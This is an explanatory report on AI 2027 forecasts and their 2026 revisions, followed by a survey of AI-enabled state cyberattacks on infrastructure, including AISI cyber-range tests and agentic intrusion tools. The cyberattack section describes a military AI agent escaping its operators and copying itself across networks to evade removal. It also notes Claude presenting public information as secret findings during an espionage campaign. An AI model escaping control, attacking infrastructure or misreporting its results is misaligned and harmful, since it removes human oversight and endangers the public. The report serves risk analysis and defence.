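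The later dates depend on the assumption that AI will speed up research. For each step, such as the one from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long people alone would need to make the software improvements, then shortened that time according to how much AI would help. They put the speed-up at 4 times for a superhuman coder, 25 times for a superhuman researcher and 2,000 times for superintelligence. The five months between the first two milestones therefore represent between 20 months and ten years of research at human speed.

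These multipliers apply only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, and AI researchers do not make chip factories grow faster. At a multiplier of 10, algorithms improve 10 times as fast while computing power grows at its usual rate, so overall progress is only about 5.5 times as fast.

AI 2027 fills the remaining gaps with its authors' judgement. They considered the story up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. They thought the developments of 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so a year in the story could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

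Even in April 2025, the story was faster than most of its authors expected. They chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year, but their medians for AGI (the dates they thought it was equally likely to arrive before or after) ranged from 2028 to 2035. A forecast's median can fall later than its most likely year if the forecast includes a long tail of slow outcomes. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they finished, that median had moved. Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least as quickly.

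### Revisions up to August 2026

The dates first moved later. In July 2025, changes to AI 2027's model pushed its median for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, released a new model with a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder. An AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo's median for it was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

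AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again, to a median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. New models had kept up the fast trend in METR's measurements, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based more on how much Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him than on measurement. That change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months, from his forecast.

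By August the group trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They also acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate, and that the answer can change the forecast enormously. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The medians moved only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, whose forecasts appeared for the first time, gave the Automated Coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. His version of the model had produced 70 and nearly 90 per cent for those dates, which he thought too confident.

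### The August 2026 calculation

The group's preferred method has a simple form that a reader can check by hand. A speed-up of 1x means that AI gives programmers no help, so the speed-up minus one measures the help. The method assumes that this quantity grows exponentially:

months needed = doubling time × log2((required speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2x, a required speed-up of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The doubling time applies to the speed-up minus one, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The speed-up would be 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty.

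| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Required speed-up | Doublings | Months | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The first row uses Kokotajlo's figures, and each other row changes one of them. The required speed-up matters least, though it seems the most speculative input. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the typical value in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The present speed-up matters most, and it could in principle be measured today.

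Measurements of how much AI speeds up work are unreliable. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4x, which is probably too high because people tend to overrate how much their tools help them. Kokotajlo settled on 2x after weighing these and other estimates. Using 1.2x instead of 4x makes the forecast date twenty months later.

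The doubling time comes mostly from the same surveys. Reported speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the speed-up minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Staff who exaggerate would distort the growth rate only if they exaggerated more each time.

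Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and programmer speed-up, gave him about the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The group also concedes that it may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its views, though it tried not to look at results while choosing.

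### How far events have followed the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own predictions with what happened. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this figure to about 75 per cent. The August update gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

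The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 per cent figure made the scenario look more accurate than it was, because it mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up that AI gave to research, on which the whole story depends, was only 17 per cent of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that the revenue of leading AI companies, 80 per cent of the prediction at the time of the grading, had since exceeded it. Revenue is fair evidence that customers find AI useful, but it does not show that AI was speeding up AI research. The group later explained part of the shortfall by lowering its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began.

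The predictions about China did less well. By August 2026, when the story has Beijing nationalising AI research, Lifland and colleagues had seen no sign of it and concluded that it had not yet happened. They are not China specialists, but thought they would probably have heard if the government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a top priority. They lacked good data on China's share of computing power, but still considered 12 per cent a reasonable estimate. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached SL3, as the story assumes for OpenBrain, because neither was secure against current AI agents.

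Their estimate of China's lag held up better. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about four months in August 2026. The group thought the true gap was larger, because a four-month lag would imply that China already had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview, which they doubted. They judged the scenario's six months basically right. Benchmarks can understate the gap if some developers tune their models to the tests more than others.

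In the scenario, OpenBrain's best public system in late 2025 is Agent-0. By early 2026, several competitors have models that match it, and one of those models has open weights. A state without a laboratory or a spy service is therefore only months behind the best public model.

China's intelligence services could steal a model without the mobilisation, so its absence does not by itself change the date of a theft. But a state that has not gathered its chips and researchers in one place would get less use out of the stolen weights, and in the scenario it would also be easier to sabotage.

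### The revision of November 2026

The forecasts moved much further on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027. They define this as the stage at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given an even chance of reaching that stage before 2029. In November the group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

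The main reason was a report published five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's central measurement was an increase from 1x to 1.9x. Four fifths of that increase is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so much acceleration by November. On this measure events are five months ahead of the scenario, although the August update had judged overall progress to be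 slower.

The 1.9x figure is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's 95 per cent interval as 1.5x to 2.8x, and a range of 1.1x to 2.9x across different ways of analysing the data. The figure falls to 1.4x when models from all developers are included, and the part due to AI would be about 1.3x if the same 80 per cent applied. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

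Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its staff saw the unredacted material. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it within the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work.

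Lifland and colleagues ran several calculations on the new evidence. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027, and extending what its staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if it must also match a much lower speed-up in May 2026. The dates are close together, but most of these methods depend on data from one company, so an error in METR's reading or in Anthropic's figures would shift nearly all of them together.

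The group published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors, and had no firm explanation for why its earlier model had been so wrong. Its forecast moved by more than a year in three months, so the latest date is less certain than it looks and could move back. Still, the new evidence has persuaded people outside the group. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company had told investors it might soon meet. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was more cautious about an earlier date. It considered it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed an early warning threshold, but judged their catastrophic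 risks to be low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions from other forecasters who had shortened their timelines and from many sceptics.

### Evidence on research judgement

Anthropic's figures show how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed over time. Lifland and colleagues derive a date of late 2027 from these figures by assuming that the trend continues without AI speeding it up further. But a count of tasks may miss the hardest part of the work, which is deciding what to study and which experiments to run.

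In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is a superhuman programmer in March 2027, but its research judgement lags because it takes longer to find out whether a research choice was good and there is less data to train on. Superhuman research follows in August. That five-month interval may be too short. If original research proves much harder to automate than programming, the first milestone could arrive roughly on time and the second could take years longer.

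Some early evidence, however, suggests that AI judgement is ahead of the scenario's schedule. Lifland and colleagues reported in August that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests this ability. In the scenario, Agent-2 still has only the judgement of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist in January 2027. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast the ability improves, and Halstead took the result as a sign that the Automated Coder was nearer too.

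However, P-Zero had not yet published these results, and its tasks had answers it could check. METR's main measurement has a similar limit because it covers well-specified tasks. Neither shows how well AI would choose between lines of research whose value takes months to become clear, and a superhuman researcher would have to make those choices better than the best people.

### The assumption of no slowdown

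All of the 2026 forecasts are conditional, which people often leave out when they quote the dates. Since August the group has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible, and the November update assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". A law, a treaty or a decision by the leading companies could slow development and make every date too early, but this would not show that the model was wrong.

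*Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reported on 1 December that Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model by six weeks, to January 2027. The company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. Delays of this length would shift the forecasts by a few months at most.

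Lifland and colleagues warned in November that if American companies trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the weights. A pause would give the companies time to improve their security. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argued that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China of four to six months. If the United States paused alone for even a year, it could expect China to catch up. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause followed by negotiations with Beijing. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China offers such a deal in November 2027, and the American president turns it down because the United States is winning.

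## A disabling cyberattack on another country's infrastructure

A state could use AI for a cyberattack before anyone builds the superhuman AI researchers described in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. Models released in 2026 can break into well-protected test networks, and state-backed hackers already use AI tools against foreign governments and businesses. It is much less certain that a state could disable a country by breaking into its networks.

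### A "splendid first cyber strike"

The best-known version of the worst case comes from *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony given to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025. Mitre, a vice president of RAND, warned that AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon". One example was an AI so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences that it makes possible a "splendid first cyber strike that completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike".

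The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where a splendid first strike destroys so much of the enemy's arsenal that the enemy cannot hit back. In Mitre's narrower version, the victim loses its ability to reply with a cyberattack but keeps its missiles, aircraft and ships. Mitre did not mention power cuts or deaths, but civilians would suffer if the attacker then attacked electricity or water, knowing that the victim could not do the same in return.

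Mitre asked the senators to imagine that, "in the next few years", an AI company announced a model equivalent to one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers. That is about six times the number of hackers that an FBI director attributed to China, and a thousand times the staff of an OC5 operation. If one copy of the model needs 16 H100 chips and can do the work of 100 programmers at once, matching a million programmers would take 160,000 H100s. The United States and China could obtain that many, but most other states could not.

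Mitre did not discuss access prepared in advance, which matters a great deal for a surprise attack. A state already inside the networks can act within minutes, while one without access has to break into each network after it decides to strike, and the victim may notice. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. AI would add to such preparations, so an estimate based only on the AI's skill will understate what an attacker with existing access could do.

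Mitre gave no probability for the strike, and two of his other points make it harder to predict. He argued that adopting a technology widely can matter more than having it first, which counts against a single decisive blow. He also warned that governments may act on what they believe a rival's AI can do, so a state that wrongly expects a first cyber strike might attack to prevent one. On RAND's page for the testimony, Mitre advised the US government to test the technology itself and to plan for surprises, including China getting ahead.

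### Military AI cyber agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe an AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a military without human direction. Such a weapon does not require AGI. In mid-2025 they found no public evidence that any state had deployed one, but they argued that AI could already help with every stage of an attack and that the main missing part was a planner reliable enough to run the whole operation.

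They expect states to build such agents for two reasons. An agent could coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel and water. It could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", which retaliates by itself if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the internet. This would appeal most to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

Dubber and Lazar worry more about an agent that escapes its operators than about an attack that goes to plan. The catastrophe would then be an accident, even though a state had built the weapon on purpose. Software doesn't run out of fuel and ammunition as a battlefield robot eventually does, and an agent that had copied itself across the world's networks could survive the loss of many copies. Defenders could never be sure they had removed the last one.

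| | Mitre's first strike | Dubber and Lazar's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The top 1% of programmers | Roughly what AI could do in 2025, plus a reliable planner |
| Scale | One million programmers at once | An agent that copies itself across many networks |
| Access prepared in advance | Not discussed | The agent gets in early and waits for a useful moment |
| Target | The enemy's means of cyber retaliation | Electricity, fuel and water |
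| Time frame | "The next few years" from March 2025 | A few years behind the AI of 2025 for the self-copying version |

Dubber and Lazar reject the objection that AI agents are too brittle, arguing that computer networks follow fixed rules and are much easier to interpret than a battlefield. They point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple self-spreading programs that did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. They also argue that nobody could verify an international ban, because a state that reveals its cyberweapons makes them useless.

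Dubber and Lazar's reply to the third objection, that a large model could not hide, is weaker. They cite several thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that the victims failed to notice in time. But a leading model takes up terabytes, and each copy needs a server full of AI chips, which could run unnoticed in few places. Dubber and Lazar admit that spreading one model over many ordinary computers would make it slow, although they regard this as an engineering problem that a rich state could solve. An escaped agent would probably have to be much less capable than the best models or much easier to find.

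### From thirty targets to a whole network

In November 2025, Anthropic published the first detailed account of a state using AI for most of a cyber operation. The company had detected the operation two months earlier and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

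Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures the amount of work Claude did, not the importance of that work, because people still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Bengio and colleagues similarly wrote in February 2026 that "autonomous attacks remain limited" because AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Agents lost track of what they had done, ran irrelevant commands and could not recover from simple errors without help. Nobody had reported an attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish.

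This finding was out of date within months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks built for practice attacks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on the institute's small, weakly defended simulated company network in April 2026. AISI had left a way into that network for the models to find, and it then built harder ranges.

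The hardest of these, Zero Energy, simulates a company network that follows many recommended cyber defence practices and has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to build with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Two OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed.

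| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. They overcame the weakness that Bengio and colleagues described, at least on this network. GPT-6.2 Astra might still fail sometimes despite its twelve successes, since a model with an 80 per cent success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The institute said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale of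 cyber risk.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

The missing safeguards matter little for a hostile state, because a state that has a model's weights can remove the safeguards itself. The missing defenders matter more, because an alert security team might notice the intruder within 15 hours and shut it out, although many organisations have no such team at night. The models also had extra access, and might not have done as well from outside. Zero Energy tested only whether models could get control of a network, so it does not measure whether they could damage a power station's machinery.

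A median run with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about a sixth of the $1,000 that RAND allows a hobbyist, whom it places in attacker class OC1. The $1 billion ceiling for an operation in class OC5 would pay for almost six million runs. The cost of AI would therefore not limit a large state's attack, but a shortage of chips might, as might a shortage of people to decide what to do with the networks it had entered.

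### Attacks on industrial equipment

Power stations, waterworks and factories use programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and motors. On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and other American agencies warned that hackers were using AI-written programs against a common family of Siemens controllers. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies called this "an active threat". They believed the hackers were studying their targets and preparing for later disruption, but did not attribute the activity to any state.

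Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that this was "the first half of an effects operation" and that the second half would take few resources. If he is right, preparing access in advance, which Mitre left out, may now be the larger part of the work. The agencies also noted that most users of the controllers do not know theirs can be reached from the internet, because an outside supplier connected them.

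In early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 American states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers. According to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), the attackers changed the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The Telegraph reported that Iranian-backed hackers had also broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the wider power supply.

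In October and November, hackers tampered with refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets and then in shops across Europe. Food spoiled, and the attacks also affected French blood banks. At first, a former FBI official called Russia "a reasonable first suspect", *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* reported on 6 November (Sabin, 2026). Others saw possible links to Iran. There was no clear evidence that the attackers had used AI.

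A month later, the security company Recorded Future thought an Iranian government-backed group or an affiliate was likely responsible. Sabin (2026), in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, adds that the company had not independently tied the group's computers to the refrigeration attacks or established that AI played a part, but had found signs that the group was building AI into its operations. OpenAI had banned accounts linked to the same group in 2024 for using ChatGPT to research industrial equipment.

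These attacks happened during a war between Iran and the United States. A security executive told Sabin that international tensions were doing more than AI to increase industrial hacking, and that the Iranians had "taken the gloves off". Iran therefore had a motive to do as much damage as possible, yet the known effects were boil-water notices, spoiled food and one plant out of service for a few days. However, Iran is not among the strongest cyber powers, and a stronger state that is not at war has good reason to hide its best access to foreign systems.

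### Automated intrusions in the autumn of 2026

AI has changed espionage faster than sabotage. In September, Anthropic reported that AI had removed much of state hackers' skill advantage over small groups (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). Its cases included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws.

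In October, a China-linked group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days. Sabin reports that the group used Artex, a program that directs AI agents through an intrusion, with a model from DeepSeek and a commercial model. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed a year earlier had about 30 targets. Not all of Vapor Panda's targets were compromised, but the campaign suggests that a shortage of skilled people limits state hackers less than it did in the SolarWinds campaign.

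Artex is one of several such programs. Google reported that hackers had used a similar one, Cairn, in an intrusion in the American aerospace industry (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*). Amazon's head of security said that suspected Chinese spies had used Cairn to find a previously unknown software flaw and break into university networks without human help. *CISA Warns AI Agents Are Speeding Up Attacks on US Agencies* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that one Chinese-speaking operator used Cairn and other AI tools in at least 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies.

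On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about these programs. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) refers to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA stressed that the programs use familiar methods against familiar weaknesses, but faster and against more targets. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA refused to say how many agencies were affected, and lists recent breaches at the departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, the CIA and the FBI. Some of these breaches may not have involved AI.

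The FBI followed with a public warning on 5 December about "largely automated cyberattacks" on governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world. The bureau said that the tools automate every step from the first scan of a target to the theft of data, and that the campaigns had run since at least October (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). It named no victims and did not describe the attacks as causing physical damage.

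### Which attacks have a known author

In several of these cases there is good evidence of a state's involvement or of AI's, but not of both.

| Incident | Responsibility | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about thirty organisations, 2025 | Anthropic blames a Chinese state-sponsored group | 80–90% of the work |
| Preparation for attacks on Siemens controllers, August 2026 | Not attributed | Wrote the attackers' programs |
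| Intrusions at American water utilities, summer 2026 | Iranian hackers suspected | Not established |
| Shutdown of a British power plant, summer 2026 | Iranian-backed hackers, according to the Telegraph | Not established |
| Refrigeration attacks in Europe, autumn 2026 | Russia and then Iran suspected | Not established |
| Vapor Panda's campaign, October 2026 | CrowdStrike links it to China | Automated much of the operation |
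| Incidents in CISA's alert, up to November 2026 | Not attributed | Automated stages of the intrusions |

Most of the attributions come from companies and journalists, and "China-linked" can describe an intelligence officer, a contractor or a sympathiser. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* refers only to "suspected" Chinese hackers. Microsoft was more definite. According to Greig, it reported that prominent state-backed groups in China were using Artex. There is thus strong evidence that states use AI to break into networks, but much weaker evidence that any state has used it to cause physical damage.

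Doubt about who carried out an attack also affects deterrence. Suspicion over the refrigeration attacks took weeks to move from Russia towards Iran, and may still be wrong. A government would hesitate to launch missiles on such evidence. But an attack that disabled a whole country would lead to a far more intensive investigation, and the victim might not wait for proof, especially during a crisis with an obvious enemy.

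### From a break-in to a disaster

An attacker who controls a company's computers can read and delete its files, but to damage a plant, the attacker also has to know what the machinery does, which settings are dangerous and which safety devices would intervene. To learn this, hackers used to need the equipment itself or long study of its manuals. AI is quickly reducing that work. An executive at the security company Claroty told Sabin that the company recently used AI to repeat six months of its own research on a make of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. If six months means about 1,000 working hours, the AI was roughly 2,000 times as fast.

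That result applies best to standard products with published manuals. Hundreds of supermarkets may have the same refrigeration system, so an attacker who understands one can disrupt them all. Large power stations and chemical plants differ more, and some of what an attacker needs to know exists only on site. Hostile states can steal that information, but they have to do so separately for each plant.

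The effects of a successful attack may not last. When hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, staff restored it within about six hours by operating equipment by hand. A modern society can cope with a day without power much more easily than with a month, when food, medicine and clean water would run short. To cause harm on that scale, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes months to replace, or keep breaking back in faster than engineers could repair the damage, which AI agents might be good at.

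Dubber and Lazar recommend that operators keep local controls, paper records and other systems that do not depend on a network, so that manual operation remains possible. They also recommend dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move from one part to another. They note that many operators have not done this, because of the cost or because they trust their outer defences. For a government worried about the worst case, this is probably the most useful advice, since it limits the damage however good the attacking AI becomes.

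Defenders also have AI. In an August 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them, according to TechInformed. By late 2026, major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand in one month. If defenders find a flaw first and everyone installs the repair, an attacker's AI can't exploit that flaw.

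Attackers can exploit a software flaw before defenders have repaired it. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with AI. News of the flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, had leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation, which suggests that defenders acted in time.

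Industrial operators would find it much harder to patch that quickly, because they cannot simply switch off a water system to install an update, as a security specialist told Sabin. Some controllers stay in service for decades. A state that saved its attack for the weeks after a flaw is patched on ordinary computers but before it is patched on industrial ones would have an advantage that better AI on both sides does not remove.

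The victim can also retaliate by other means. Even if Mitre's strike worked completely, a nuclear-armed victim would still have its nuclear weapons, and most countries could use conventional forces, call on allies or impose economic sanctions. To prevent any serious retaliation, the attacker would also have to disable military command, including nuclear command, which is a different and more dangerous task.

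Even Mitre's narrower aim would be difficult to achieve completely. The target's cyber force needs only some computers, a connection and tools that it can store offline. It may also have hidden access to the attacker's infrastructure, and its allies may have more. The attacker would have to find nearly all of this in advance, and could not test whether it had succeeded. This uncertainty gives a cautious government a strong reason not to try, but it would deter a government much less if that government believed war was coming anyway.

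### The cryptographic weaknesses

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets computers verify identities. The companies informed the US government. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked them to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

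The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks.

Unlike an AI that breaks into networks one at a time, a serious weakness in a widely used form of cryptography could expose many systems at once, including well-managed ones with every update installed. Replacing the cryptography throughout a country's infrastructure would take years. This is the closest thing in the evidence to Mitre's sudden "wonder weapon", and it came from AI that is not superintelligent.

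The mathematical result would still solve only part of the attacker's problem. A state that could read an electricity company's messages or pass as one of its engineers would get in more easily, but it would need just as much knowledge of the plant, and the victim could recover and retaliate in the same ways. The first countries to learn of a weakness can also protect themselves first, and in this case the United States learned first. A hostile state would have to discover the result independently or steal it. A mathematical result, like the know-how behind a model, would be easier to steal than the model's weights.

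*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure and against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If that is right, a pause in the United States would be more certain to delay the repairs than to delay a rival. But more research could also create more secrets to steal before the repairs are in place. How serious that risk is depends on what the companies found, which they have not made public.

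### Official forecasts and what happened

The clearest published time frames come from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, rated fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" up to 2027 (about 25 to 35 per cent on the British government's probability scale) and predicted that skilled people would still be needed. The NCSC also saw a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50 per cent) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve.

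| Forecast | Made by | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | NCSC, May 2025 | Amazon reports intrusions with no human assistance; the FBI reports tools that automate every step |
| In the near term, only highly capable states will get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations | NCSC, May 2025 | Anthropic reports that small groups can run campaigns that once required a state |
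| AI will transform cyber attack and defence in months, not years | Five Eyes intelligence alliance, June 2026 | A wave of automated intrusions from October |
| An "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months | Head of the NCSC, 3 November 2026 | Response firms report 30–100% more breaches than a year earlier |
| AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years | NCSC, November 2026 | Similar attacks already reported in the United States |

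The first forecast now looks wrong or nearly wrong. It could be correct on a strict reading, because people still set the goals in most of these campaigns, and officials may not consider the university intrusions "advanced". Events with a probability of 25 to 35 per cent also happen fairly often. But the NCSC had expected AI to assist skilled hackers through 2027, and by the end of 2026 AI was replacing them in much of their work. The centre did warn that "technical surprise is likely".

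The later forecasts came true much sooner. On 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen attacks rise in step with the number of newly discovered flaws, according to Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Four weeks later, companies that help hacking victims were turning clients away, and they told Reuters that breaches over the past month were 30 to 100 per cent above the previous year.

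The two-year forecast in NCSC's *Cyber chief* runs to late 2028, but comparable American attacks suggest that two years is too long. A few weeks after the forecast, CISA had already dealt with AI-driven intrusions at operators of critical infrastructure. Those were only intrusions, however, and the British forecast would matter much more if it turned out to mean attacks that stop services. On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organisations that progress in frontier models had changed their risk.

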